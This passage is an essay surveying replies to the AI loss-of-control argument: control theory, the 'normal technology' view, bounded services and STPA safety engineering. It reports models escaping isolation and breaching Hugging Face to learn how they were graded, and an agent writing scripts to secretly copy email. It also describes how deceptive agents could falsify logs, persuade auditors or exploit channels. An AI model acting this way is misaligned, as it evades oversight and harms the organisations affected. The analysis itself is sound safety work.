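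Perrier expects critics to call such methods infeasible for real AI systems, and replies that stochastic control represents uncertainty explicitly, so it can at least estimate how much control people have. Such an estimate would be useful, but it wouldn't be a guarantee, because the toy model assumes that someone knows how each weight affects the score, and nobody knows this for a large language model. To link the training layer with the behaviour layer, Perrier suggests LQG, which Doyle found has no guaranteed margins. The proposal gives researchers common terms for comparing safeguards, but they would still need a trustworthy model of the network to prove much with it.

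### Requisite variety

Control theory also supplies an argument for the other side. In 1956, the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby formulated the law of requisite variety. In this law, the environment makes one of *D* moves, and a regulator answers with one of *R* responses. If different moves always lead to different outcomes under the same response, the regulator cannot reduce the number of possible outcomes below *D*/*R*. With 12 moves and 3 responses, at least 4 outcomes remain. To guarantee a single outcome, the regulator needs 12 responses.

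The law fits well with the argument against full control in Yampolskiy's *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022). Here people are the regulator, and they must respond to the machine's moves. A system far more capable than its overseers has more moves than they have responses, so some outcomes will always be outside their control.

The engineer's reply is to reduce *D*. Only moves that reach the process count towards *D*, and these can be far fewer than the moves the machine can consider. If a bounded actuator passes only 3 of the 12 moves, a regulator with 3 responses may be able to hold the outcome steady. The law's condition also fails in many practical cases, because one response can deal with many moves at once. Cutting a motor's power, for example, stops it whichever of the 12 moves the controller had chosen. Ashby's law therefore shows that an overseer who leaves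 the machine's options open has to match them, but not that a simple overseer must lose to a complex machine.

Yampolskiy thinks that partial control is probably insufficient in most cases. Restricting a system to three possible moves also limits its usefulness, since it can help only with tasks that those moves can accomplish. And possible moves are easier to count at a valve than in a channel that carries text for people to read and act on.

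*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) uses requisite variety without assuming that people have to control the machine. The paper defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. This requires the ability to set and reset goals, a working control loop, requisite variety, and enough agreement between the goals of the parts and those of the whole. Variety is interpreted broadly to include how strongly and how often one can intervene, and whether one's decisions make use of the power available. A lack of reaction time therefore counts as a lack of variety, so the overseer with the two-hour delay lacks variety even though the correction is as strong as before.

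By this definition, people can keep control of their food supply without directing the AI systems involved in it. They can also lose control of it when AI systems merely disrupt it, even if those systems are far below superintelligence and gain no control themselves. This is a useful correction to both the engineers' reply and Yampolskiy's argument. Limiting a machine's actuators protects whatever the machine can't reach, but people must also still have another way to achieve their goals if the machine fails.

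### Which premises this answers

The reply is strongest against premise 5, even though control engineers rarely discuss deception. A safety filter constrains every controller that acts through it, so engineers don't have to infer from tests whether the controller's intentions are good. They still have to test the filter, but a filter with no goals does not behave better during an inspection.

It also answers premise 1 for every variable that someone has listed and can measure. For unlisted variables, only the quantilizer provides a bound, and only where people have a baseline they can trust. The answer to premise 2 is only partial. Limits can cap the damage from a bad objective, but each limit is itself an imperfect measure, and an optimiser will operate right at that limit.

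Premise 3 stands because none of these methods removes a system's reason to gain resources or avoid shutdown, although bounded actuators restrict how far it can act on that reason. The answer to premise 4 is that a search finds no gap as long as the model is accurate and the machine cannot reach the sensors, limits and switches. Premise 6 depends on the process being controlled. Overseers can correct one failure after another if deviations die out by themselves or grow slowly enough for people to react, but the engineers' own equation supports the pessimists if deviations grow faster.

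## The reply from how technology is built and used: capability is not power

The control engineers' guarantees apply only after someone has connected a controller to a plant. Other critics of the argument ask why anyone would connect a strong optimiser to anything important in the first place. In their view, the argument is wrong about how machines come to affect the world. A system can do so only through products that people build, buy, install and give access to, and someone can refuse at each step.

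Some of these critics deny one of the six premises. Others agree that the system described in the premises would be dangerous, but expect that people will not build it or will not give it the access it would need. The second reply is a forecast of what companies and their customers will do, so their behaviour can prove it wrong.

### Capability and power

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave the fullest version of this reply in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay the Knight Institute published in April 2025. They distinguish a system's capability, roughly what it can do, from its power, its ability to modify its environment. The fear of losing control then involves two steps: growing capability gives AI systems more power, and powerful systems act against people's interests. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capability will probably keep growing indefinitely, but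 they want to block the first step by keeping capable systems from gaining much power. They note that people who fear superintelligence are pessimistic about blocking that step and concentrate on preventing the second through alignment.

Suppose the factory's planning software from premise 1 becomes the best planner in the world. If it can only print a budget for a manager to sign, it still can't spend anything. Even mediocre software can empty the company's account if it can make payments from it.

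Narayanan and Kapoor think discussions of control focus too much on two extremes. One is alignment, which leaves safety decisions to the AI, and the other is having a person approve every action. They list many controls in between, mostly from system safety and computer security.

| Control | How it works | Example in the factory |
|---|---|---|
| Auditing | Someone assesses the system before release, at intervals afterwards, or both | An accountant compares last year's plans with the owner's aims |
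| Monitoring | Staff watch in real time and step in when behaviour departs from what they expect | The manager gets an alert when abatement spending drops sharply |
| Fail-safe | The system falls back to a safe state when it malfunctions | The factory reverts to last month's budget |
| Circuit breaker | Operations stop automatically at a preset threshold | Payments stop once the day's total passes 5 units |
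| Least privilege | The system gets only the access its task requires | The software can read the accounts but cannot borrow |
| Formal verification | A mathematical proof shows that code meets its specification | No payment can exceed the approved budget |

Like bounded actuators, these controls leave the incentive in premise 3 in place and restrict only how a system can act on it. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, add that many limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it cannot overcome them by improving its own design. This is a good answer to the worry that a machine could escape by rewriting its code, but a weaker answer to premise 4, under which the machine looks for weaknesses in the people or mechanisms that maintain those limits. The controls also work only where a company installs them, so this is a reply of the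 second kind.

### The objection to "superintelligence"

Narayanan and Kapoor deny premise 4 outright. It requires a system much more capable than the people guarding it, and they doubt that this idea makes sense. Modern people have nearly the same biology as their distant ancestors but far more power over their surroundings, because they have better tools and knowledge. The two see AI as another such tool, so they think the right comparison is between an AI system and people who use AI. They see no useful sense in which the system alone would be more intelligent.

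They admit exceptions such as chess, where speed of calculation matters and a human partner can hardly do better than defer to the machine. But they think few real tasks are like chess, and when a job does need superhuman speed, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build narrow automatic tools for the fast parts and keep people in charge of the whole. They also predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. In both areas, they argue, chance limits how well anyone can do, and people have nearly reached that limit.

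The second prediction covers only persuading people to act "against their own interests". Narayanan and Kapoor discount an experiment in which subjects could forfeit a £20 bonus to charity, because people often give to charity voluntarily. By that standard, a machine that outdid professional fundraisers would not refute the prediction. Such a machine could still defeat a safeguard, because a technician who grants it extra access may believe that he is doing his job.

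The comparison with people who use AI also assumes that their AI works for them, which they can't verify if premise 5 is right.

### Slow diffusion

The essay's other main argument is that AI takes time to spread, even when invention is fast. Narayanan and Kapoor separate the invention of AI methods from the development of products, the decision to adopt those products, and their spread through society, which they call diffusion. The later stages can go only as fast as organisations change. Factories got little benefit from electric motors for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and working practices around production lines. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but that use took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

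Diffusion is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. In an earlier study, Narayanan, Kapoor and their collaborators listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or child maltreatment. Most relied on simple, decades-old statistical techniques. A sepsis prediction tool from the medical software company Epic shows the risk of using more complex models. It seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing the tool had partly relied on the diagnosis it was supposed to make.

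This is an objection to premise 6. If dangerous uses spread over decades, people get many chances to correct mistakes. The economic evidence mostly fits slow adoption. The journalist Derek Thompson observed in May 2026 that American unemployment was still below 5% and growth was average, three and a half years after the release of ChatGPT. In *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose scenario *AI 2027* describes a rapid takeover, disputed the claim that dangerous uses spread slowly. It argued that professionals such as doctors and lawyers had started using chatbots for consequential work without waiting for their institutions. The Epic case also supports both sides, since hospitals were already using the tool when its failures came to light.

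A more serious gap is that slow diffusion protects only against harm from widespread use. In July 2026, during internal cybersecurity tests, models at the AI company OpenAI got around the controls meant to isolate them from the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The main model involved was a research model that OpenAI had never released, so the harm did not depend on customers adopting it. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan conceded that their original essay had paid too little attention to risks during development and evaluation.

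### Bounded tasks

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, made a related argument in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He objected to picturing advanced AI as a single agent with goals of its own. AI companies could instead provide a large collection of services, each doing a bounded task to a standard and a deadline. Together the services could do every task a general agent could, including developing new services. In one of his examples, a superhuman translator would need to know a great deal about the world but would have no reason to act on that knowledge beyond producing the translation.

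Drexler also challenges the link between strong optimisation and danger. A bounded task uses time, computing power and materials, and strong optimisation reduces that use. A translation service that loses points for every second of computing will not plan for an hour to acquire a data centre, because the planning would lower its score without improving the translation. The more strongly its developers optimise the service, the less it can do besides the task. Drexler therefore rejects premise 3 for bounded tasks. He accepts more of the danger for open-ended agents, but says people can get the same benefits without building them.

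The argument works to the extent that the objective counts the relevant downsides. If the service could finish sooner by running on somebody else's computers, and the objective did not penalise using them, strong optimisation would favour doing so, which is premise 1 again. The OpenAI models had tasks with definite ends, but they still broke into Hugging Face to find out, in Kapoor and Narayanan's description, how the evaluation was grading them. The tasks defined what counted as finishing but did not limit what the models could do on the way. Drexler could fairly reply that a general-purpose model with tools for attacking computers is not the kind of narrow service he had in mind.

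But the essayist Gwern Branwen had argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that people won't stay with narrow services when general agents are available, because a system that can act as well as advise is faster and more profitable. A collection of services can also end up with as much influence as one agent. In *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter suggests that chief executives could defer much of their strategy to many narrow systems at once. The company would then be following machines even though nobody had built a general agent.

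### Long plans in an uncertain world

Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman, then computer scientists at Harvard, argued in a 2022 essay that AI will change the world but won't take it over by playing "3-dimensional chess". They said the real world is so noisy that extra computing power soon stops improving long-range plans. The usual takeover story depends on such plans, because it requires a system with long-term goals to outmanoeuvre people over months or years. Extra computing power helps most with short, well-defined tasks, which people can give to AI systems without long-term goals. A hostile long-term planner would therefore face people equipped with excellent short-term tools, and its skill at planning might give it little advantage over them.

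Planning can have such limited returns because forecast errors can grow quickly. If the errors in a forecast double every month, halving the initial error keeps the forecast useful for one extra month. Ten extra months require initial data about a thousand times as accurate (2¹⁰ = 1,024). This doesn't happen in chess, because the board changes only by legal moves and both players can see all of it.

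This weakens premises 3 and 4 for elaborate schemes to take power. But a system can do damage with a short plan if it gets quick feedback on each step, as it does when breaking into computers. An attempt succeeds or fails within seconds, and the attacker can try again. The break-in at Hugging Face lasted roughly two and a half days, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* (2026). Kapoor and Narayanan now single out cyberattacks as an urgent risk because agents can carry them out autonomously. They also admit they underrated how unevenly AI abilities develop, and so how quickly those abilities could improve in a field like hacking.

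### Engineers who test before they trust

In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), the psychologist Steven Pinker found it strange that the people in these stories are brilliant enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to put it in charge without testing it. Real engineers, he argued, develop technology gradually, design it to satisfy several requirements at once, and test it before they use it. He also thought that weighing conflicting goals is part of what intelligence means, so a machine that wrecked everything else to satisfy one instruction would be stupid. The first point is a prediction that engineers will not trust an untested system, and the second denies premise 1.

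The point about intelligence depends on the definition of intelligence. An intelligent machine may understand that its owner also wants clean air, but the factory software picks 100/0/0 because of how it scores plans, regardless of what it understands.

In 2024 Yann LeCun argued for gradual development by comparing AI to aviation. He wrote that worrying about how to control AI much smarter than people was like worrying in 1925 about how to make jet airliners safe. Nobody could have solved that problem then, because nobody had invented the turbojet. Twin-engine aircraft can now carry people across oceans safely, which took decades of careful engineering and no special formula for safety. LeCun's comparison is an argument against premise 6, because he expects there to be many tries, with safety methods developing alongside the machines.

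The comparison is a persuasive argument for waiting until a technology exists before designing safety measures for it. But by 2026 engineers had actual agents to study, so it no longer gives much reason to wait. It also applies only to failures that testing can reveal, which excludes the deception in premise 5.

Narayanan and Kapoor's essay applies the same reasoning to a robot sent to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible. If it breaks traffic laws or steals, its owners will shut it down and redesign it long before anyone puts it in charge of something important. A deceptive system would behave well on such errands, but they expect developers to detect the deception with the help of AI and by examining the system's internals, and they rely on safeguards elsewhere if detection fails. They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that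 research could settle whether it is. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which in early 2025 had about a 2% estimated chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements resolved the question. The comparison is a reason to do the research, but a deceptive AI could mislead the researchers studying it, a problem astronomers did not have with YR4.

Pinker's confidence in engineers has looked less justified since the summer of 2026. Kapoor and Narayanan agree with security practitioners that OpenAI had not protected itself adequately, and they write that known methods would have prevented the incident. They say they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions.

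### Firms and states

Bowkis argued in 2025 that states and firms are far more powerful than any individual, yet people still restrain them. If this is right, an entity more powerful than us is not necessarily beyond our control, and premises 4 and 6 lose much of their force. This reply is a denial, since it accepts that people will build powerful systems.

CSET's *Machines Bureaucracies and Markets as Artificial Intelligences*, from a research centre at Georgetown University, treats bureaucracies and markets as earlier artificial intelligences. Their supporters also described them as reliable, value-free ways to make decisions, and regulation followed when they failed. The paper predicts that machine intelligence will go through a similar crisis, but under the influence of bureaucracies and markets that already hold power.

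But firms and states are made of people, and most of the restraints on them depend on that. Employees can refuse orders or tell a newspaper. A company's directors can go to prison, and they think no faster than judges do. A firm run by software would keep its legal duties but lose many of these internal restraints. Stuart Russell asked an Indian audience in November 2026, "How do we retain power forever over entities far more powerful than ourselves?", as the Hindustan Times reported. People have not managed that even with states, some of which have escaped all restraint for years at a time. Still, the comparison with firms and states shows that power over others need not be total or permanent, and that restraint can come from rivals and laws as well as from good intentions.

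### Objections to the word "normal"

Many readers have objected to the label. When Narayanan explained it to the political scientist Yascha Mounk in Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary* (2026), Mounk replied that a technology on the scale of electricity still sounded fairly abnormal. Narayanan and Kapoor have answered several times that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable, and that they are rejecting the idea that AI is a separate species that determines its own future.

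*AI is not normal technology*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says the important question is whether AI might change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology. How fast AI spreads does not settle that question or the question of control, because slow diffusion does not prevent the gradual loss of control that Grace described. Narayanan and Kapoor think that if AI is normal technology, slow harms such as inequality and the concentration of power are more important than sudden catastrophe, but unlikely to be existential.

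The argument is also conditional. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defends the framework as correct "unless and until" some discontinuity occurs, for example through self-improving AI. He adds that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. In a 2025 joint statement, he, Kapoor and members of the AI Futures Project agreed that AI able to do nearly everything people can would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon. So the two camps disagree largely about whether and when such AI will arrive, and the normal-technology view offers less guidance if it does.

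Kapoor and Narayanan think the 2026 incidents support their expectation of continuity. The agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their traces when their behaviour became public, and the public reacted fiercely. This is evidence against a first failure that comes without any warning. It is weaker evidence that warnings will continue, because people mainly catch agents that hide their traces badly.

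### The demand for agents with broad access

The forecast that people will withhold power from AI depends largely on market incentives. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay argues that poorly controlled AI will make too many mistakes to be good business, citing self-driving cars as evidence. Waymo expanded cautiously and became the leader. Cruise, which was more aggressive, lost its licence and was due to shut down in 2025. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. In social media, however, competition from TikTok pushed its rivals to rely more on recommendation algorithms, and the companies faced few consequences for any harm because it was hard to trace to a particular product.

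Agents seem likely to resemble social media in some uses and cars in others, but customers clearly want them to have access to their accounts and files. The Indian Express's *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* (2026) describes agents that open email, browse the web, write code and operate other software with little human involvement. An assistant needs access to a mailbox to answer email. Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, normally asks permission before it runs commands, but it has an option called "dangerously skip permissions" for users who would rather not be asked. In early 2026, OpenClaw, a free agent that people connect to their files, messages and email accounts, gained a huge following within weeks.

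Such access carries a real risk. In November 2026, the Hindustan Times reported, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written, but never run, scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient.

Narayanan and Kapoor anticipate this pressure, which they call an "ever-present temptation" to let AI complete larger tasks from end to end. They expect the added risk to act as a natural check. But they also warn that a company whose staff approve every action will tend either to turn those staff into rubber stamps or to lose out to a less safe competitor, in which case the market removes the control.

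Whether the market favours keeping human reviewers depends on who pays for an agent's mistakes. Suppose an agent makes one serious error in 10,000 actions, and a reviewer who would catch it costs $5 per action. If each error costs the company $20,000, the expected loss is $2 per action, so the company saves money by doing without the reviewer. If each error also costs outsiders $100,000, the total expected loss is $12 per action and the reviewer is worth keeping, but the company has no reason to count the $10 that falls on outsiders.

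The forecast is therefore most believable where a failure is visible and the company bears its cost, or where a regulator must approve the product, as with medical devices. For email, code and the web, customers have already granted the access they were forecast to withhold. Kapoor and Narayanan now want the law to make AI companies liable for what their agents do. In the example, this would raise the company's expected loss from $2 to $12 and give it a reason to keep the reviewer.

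## The system-safety position: the methods exist, but AI developers rarely use them

Liability would give a company a reason to keep the reviewer, but the company would still have to work out what the reviewer needs to see or be able to stop. Safety engineers in aviation, spaceflight and other hazardous industries have methods for doing this. Those who have turned to AI take the risk seriously but don't accept that it lies beyond engineering. Their main complaint is that AI developers rarely use these methods.

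### Accidents without a broken part

Traditional safety analysis splits a system into parts, estimates how often each part fails, and combines the estimates. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the example of a tank that bursts after moisture corrodes its wall. A thicker wall would break that chain of events.

This approach suits parts that fail at random. Software doesn't wear out, and it can cause an accident while meeting all of its requirements. The Mars Polar Lander's software used leg sensors to detect touchdown and shut down the descent engines. Unfolding the legs produced false signals, so the software shut the engines down 40 metres above the surface. The legs, sensors and software all worked as designed, but the software's requirements didn't cover the false signals.

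Nancy Leveson, a computer scientist at MIT, developed STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), an accident model that covers such cases. It treats safety as a control problem. An accident happens when a system's controllers fail to enforce a constraint, such as "the engines stay on until the lander is on the ground". The controllers can include software, operators, managers, regulators and courts. Each acts on a process model, which is its representation of whatever it controls. Thomas (2024) traces the lander's crash back around the control loop. The computer gave an unsafe command because its process model placed the lander on the ground. The model was wrong because vibration in the legs had produced a touchdown signal in mid-air.

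*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies Leveson's ideas to AI, including her definition of a hazard as a state of the whole system that leads to a loss under worst-case conditions. One of its examples is software that predicts where crime will occur. Developers can correct the predictions for bias, but officers who use the software will still make more arrests in any neighbourhoods that the police already patrol more heavily. Those arrests then become training data for the next version. Testing the model alone would miss this hazard, because it arises from how the model, the officers and the data interact.

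Dobbe also lists four things any controller needs: a goal that includes the safety constraints, a way to act on the process, enough feedback to know the state of the process, and a model of how it behaves. Someone overseeing an AI system needs all four, and their model must also cover the AI's behaviour.

### A coding agent and a live service

STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) is Leveson's method for finding hazards before an accident happens. Suppose an online shop lets a coding agent change the live service that takes customers' orders. An on-call engineer approves each change and can undo it.

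In the first step, the shop's managers and other interested parties name the losses they want to prevent, such as customers paying and receiving nothing, the shop being unable to trade, or customers' personal details leaking. The analysts then look for hazards that could lead to these losses. One hazard is that the service takes payments without recording the orders. The corresponding constraint is that the service must record every order it takes payment for.

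In the second step, the analysts draw the control structure, which shows who or what can give commands and what feedback comes back.

| Controller | Commands | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Managers | Set deadlines and decide who may stop a release | Sales figures and incident reports |
| Engineer on call | Approve a change, undo it or switch the agent off | The agent's summary of the change and a chart of errors |
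| Coding agent | Write a change and order its release | Test results and the release system's status messages |
| Release system | Update the servers and the order database | Replies from the servers and the database |

The drawing alone can reveal flaws. Here the engineer is supposed to check the agent, but most of what the engineer knows about a change comes from the agent.

The third step takes each command and asks when it could cause a hazard. Leveson and Thomas give four possibilities: the controller fails to give the command, gives it when it is unsafe, gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order, or stops it too soon or continues it too long. Two unsafe control actions in the shop are:

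- The agent deletes an old database field while some servers are still running software that saves delivery addresses there.
- The engineer does not stop the release while the service is taking payments without recording orders.

The context matters in both. The same deletion would be harmless an hour later, once every server had the new software.

In the fourth step, analysts look for causes. The agent might delete the field too early because the release system reports "complete" as soon as it has told every server to update, although some servers take an hour to finish. The agent would then have a false process model, as the lander did. It might also delete the field too early because its score depends on how quickly it closes each task, so waiting lowers the score. Even if the agent gives its commands in the right order, the release system might carry them out all at once.

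The engineer might fail to act because the servers log an unsaved order as a warning, and the chart shows only errors. The agent also reported in its summary that the change succeeded. Even an engineer who suspects a problem may need a manager's permission to halt a release during a big sale. Someone who approves 50 changes a day may also have stopped reading them closely. Dobbe repeats Leveson's lesson that operator error is a product of the operator's environment, so telling the engineer to concentrate harder would do little good.

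These causes suggest specific remedies. The release system can refuse to delete a field that any running server still uses. A separate program can compare the payment company's records with the orders in the database and alert the engineer when they differ. Managers can authorise the engineer in advance to stop any release.

### Strict control without the six premises

In this example, the release system's misleading message is enough to cause the loss, even if the agent's objective is sound. The agent doesn't seek power, hide anything or search for gaps in its safeguards. The shop can therefore justify strict controls without accepting any of the six premises.

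If some of the premises are true, they add causes to the analysis. For example, a deceptive agent might write a false summary on purpose, but comparing payments with orders would expose the missing orders whether the agent was lying or mistaken. In STPA, a misaligned AI is a possible cause of a hazard, not a hazard itself. Leveson and Thomas warn analysts against listing causes such as "brake failure" as hazards, because this makes other causes easier to overlook.

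The premises do affect how strong a safeguard has to be. A rule in the release system will stop an agent that is mistaken about which servers have updated, but it may not stop one that is looking for a way to finish sooner and has permission to edit the release system's code. The analysts would have to include that permission in the control structure and probably take it away.

Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer then at the security company Trail of Bits, reaches a similar conclusion from the definition of safety in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023). Khlaaf objects that AI researchers often equate safety with alignment, meaning that a system does what people intend. Engineers treat what people intend as a requirement, and safety concerns the harm a system can do even when it meets its requirements. Oversight and risk assessment are therefore necessary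 even when a system is well aligned. A perfectly obedient agent would still lose the shop's orders if a manager told it to delete the field at the wrong moment.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) describes how to build one from STPA results. The top-level claim is that the system is safe to deploy. Below it are claims that the safeguards prevent each loss, then each hazard, then each unsafe control action and its causes. At the lowest level is evidence that particular safeguards work.

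For the shop, one branch would run from "customers get what they pay for" down to "the release system refuses to delete a field in use". The evidence could be a test in which the release system had many chances to delete such a field and refused every time. If the shop later changes the release system, the engineers can see which claims to recheck. They couldn't tell this from a general statement that the agent passed its tests.

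A safety case can be wrong, and the people who write it may have reasons not to look too hard for mistakes. Safety practice in high-hazard industries therefore adds independent challenge, in which people outside the design team look for flaws in the argument, and gives someone the authority to halt operations when the evidence no longer supports the safety claim. Even then, a safety case can become mere paperwork. In support of keeping the analysis focused on action, Mylius cites the Nimrod Review, a 2009 report on the loss in Afghanistan of a British military aircraft that had a safety case.

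### STPA on an AI company's own agent

Mylius tried STPA on a scenario much closer to the argument about loss of control, taken from a sketch of a safety case by Korbak and colleagues. In the scenario, an AI company uses a language-model agent to run research experiments on secret code, without knowing whether it can trust the agent. Other models and a human auditor check the agent's work, and a team of developers can shut it down.

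The analysis listed 18 hazards and concentrated on one, in which the agent sends sensitive data outside the company. Mylius then worked out possible causes for four unsafe control actions. In the first, the developers notice an attempted leak but delay the shutdown because they are under commercial pressure to finish research, and the security staff lack the authority to overrule the research managers. In the second, a bug stops the system from erasing the agent's memory between tasks, and nothing checks that the erasure worked. In the third, the agent can persuade the auditor to approve malicious work because its messages reach the auditor, the company doesn't rotate auditors, and nobody checks the auditor's decisions. In the fourth, information remains elsewhere in the system after the agent's memory is reset.

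Several of these causes are organisational and would not show up in any test of the model. Mylius concludes that STPA can identify causes that less structured methods may miss, and that addressing them would strengthen the safety case.

The evidence for this is suggestive but limited. The company was hypothetical, and Korbak and colleagues had not tried to make their sketch exhaustive. Mylius also did not have a second team analyse the same scenario with another method, and he acknowledges that other systematic approaches might find the same causes. He recommends a trial at a real company, with information from its developers.

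STPA has a longer record outside AI, although much of the evidence comes from people who helped develop it. Leveson and Thomas report that, in every comparison they know of, STPA found all the scenarios that older methods found, and more. Thomas also co-wrote the account of a trial at Google, in which two engineers used STPA part-time for five months and found defects in Google's systems. Finding these defects earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

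Mylius also examined AI companies' published safety frameworks. In September 2025, these mentioned workshops, expert discussions and forecasting, but none described a systematic way to identify hazards. A company could use such a method without publishing it, but outsiders can't judge whether it has looked hard enough for hazards unless they know how it searched.

Developers could reply that such analysis is slow and expensive in a fast-moving field. Mylius answers that a company can start with the most serious potential losses and reuse much of the work for later products. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, whom Mylius cites, raises a harder objection. He doubts that AI companies will produce safety cases that justify high confidence, because they would find it difficult to secure their systems well enough and to rule out that a model is scheming against them. If he is right, analysts can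 still trace the hazards, but some claims in the safety case will lack adequate evidence.

### Which methods carry over to AI

Safety engineers disagree about how far their tools apply to AI. Khlaaf rejects methods designed for hardware, such as failure modes and effects analysis, which examines how each component might fail. These methods rely on measured rates of random failure, whereas software failures come from flaws in the design. She also warns that some methods that give engineers confidence in ordinary software, such as formal verification, don't transfer to machine-learning models, because a model's design determines how it learns but not what it will learn.

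Setting a numerical target is difficult too. Suppose a standard allows a safety function to fail at most once in 1,000 demands. About 3,000 independent trials without a failure would support the claim that a function meets this standard with 95% confidence, because a function that failed more often would have less than a 5% chance of passing them all (0.999 to the power 3,000). But the calculation works only if the trials resemble future use. A language model may receive requests unlike any in its tests, and under premise 5 it may also behave differently in tests because it recognises them.

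Khlaaf proposes that developers define an operational design domain, meaning the conditions in which a system is supposed to work. The idea comes from self-driving cars, where approval to drive on motorways in clear weather doesn't extend to city streets or snow. For the coding agent, the domain might include handling ordinary faults in the order service while an engineer is on call, but exclude changes to customer records or the release system.

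A general-purpose model has no such domain. Khlaaf says its risks are intractable to assess because it has too many possible uses, and that developers should assess each intended use separately. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a response to the *International AI Safety Report*, goes further and concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron. Safety engineers who take this view think people can control particular AI systems in particular settings, but that nobody can make a model safe for every use, even if developers improve their practice. Their view conflicts with the demand for agents that have broad access and tasks with no fixed boundary.

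### What if the system breaks its constraints?

STAMP grew out of work on aircraft, spacecraft and industrial plants, whose parts don't try to get round the rules. People who worry about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do most of the intellectual work people do, may object that an AGI would not stay within its constraints just because engineers had written them down.

In STPA, however, the design has to enforce each constraint, and analysts examine how that enforcement could fail. Leveson and Thomas say that a control structure "does not assume obedience". They also tell analysts to list an unsafe control action even when a safeguard exists to catch it, because the safeguard may fail in the worst case. The method also covers deliberate harm. Slides from INCOSE, the professional body for systems engineers, define safety to include intentional losses, and therefore security.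 An AGI that disobeys its operators is therefore within the method's scope.

*Engineering a Safer World*, a 2026 essay named after Leveson's 2012 book, applies her approach to loss of control. Its author, who modelled such risks at the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that AI differs from most technology because it can influence any level of the hierarchy meant to control it. An agent could falsify the logs its operators rely on, and AI could help companies lobby regulators or replace the employees who might have raised an alarm. The essay describes loss of control as a series of breaches, each of which can make the next easier. On this account, people may have several chances to intervene before the point of no return, so premise 6 need not apply to the early breaches.

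The agent's influence on the engineer also complicates the diagram. Leveson and Thomas distinguish control, which always serves a goal, from feedback, which a component can provide without knowing the goal. If the coding agent words its summaries to get changes approved, it is controlling the engineer through a channel labelled as feedback. Leveson and Thomas say that mislabelling a channel usually makes little difference, because analysts examine faulty feedback in the fourth step anyway. But the analysts have to ask when a false summary would help the agent, as well as when the agent might be mistaken.

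The remaining weakness is that people carry out the analysis. Leveson and Thomas say their four types of unsafe control action are provably complete, but analysts can still leave a channel out of the diagram or fail to think of a context. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a more formal way to list causes, partly so that reviewers can find gaps. This should help analysts search more thoroughly, but under premise 4 they are competing with a machine that may search better than they do.

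Mylius suggests that language models could do more of the work. This might narrow that difference, but the analysts would then have to analyse the models too. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) addresses this problem by applying STPA to AI tools that carry out safety analysis. Its control structure includes the language model, the software that checks the model's output, and an engineer on call. Like the engineer at the shop, this one needs a source of information other than the model.

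## Do limits on a machine's channels limit its effects?

Engineers who want to control a machine without trusting it usually limit its channels. A bounded actuator restricts how much the machine can do through a channel, and a sandbox restricts which channels it has. Both protect the outside world only if engineers can predict the effects of whatever passes through those channels.

Limiting the capacity of a machine's channels does not always limit its effects. A valve that passes ten litres a second can release at most 36,000 litres in an hour, but a small amount of data can have large effects. If a sandbox's only link to the outside carries 100 characters a second, a stolen 20-character password crosses it in a fifth of a second and may give the machine the use of another computer with a much faster link. People are also channels of this kind. A technician who accepts a machine's argument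 can do for it anything he has the authority to do.

A machine's reach includes everything it can affect indirectly, through a chain of channels. A factory's planning software may only be able to email the manager, but the manager can make payments and give orders to the maintenance staff, so both are two steps away from the software. Least privilege therefore has to hold along the whole chain. Engineers expect to achieve this by finding and closing the links that matter, while people who accept premise 4 expect a strong optimiser to find a link the engineers missed.

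### How much has to pass through

The safest sandbox would have no channels. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers considered running an AI in a simulated world that lets no information in or out. He concluded that a perfectly sealed system would be useless, because people could not observe what it did. Anyone who builds an AI for a purpose therefore has to let some information through and decide how much.

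A narrow channel limits how many different messages a machine can choose from, but not the consequences of each message. A machine allowed a single yes-or-no answer has two possible messages. Twenty such answers allow about a million combinations (2²⁰), and a page of text allows vastly more. Yet a single false "yes" to the question "Is this bridge safe?" could kill people. A narrow channel is safe when its users know what each message would lead them to do and can accept the worst result.

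### The attack on Hugging Face

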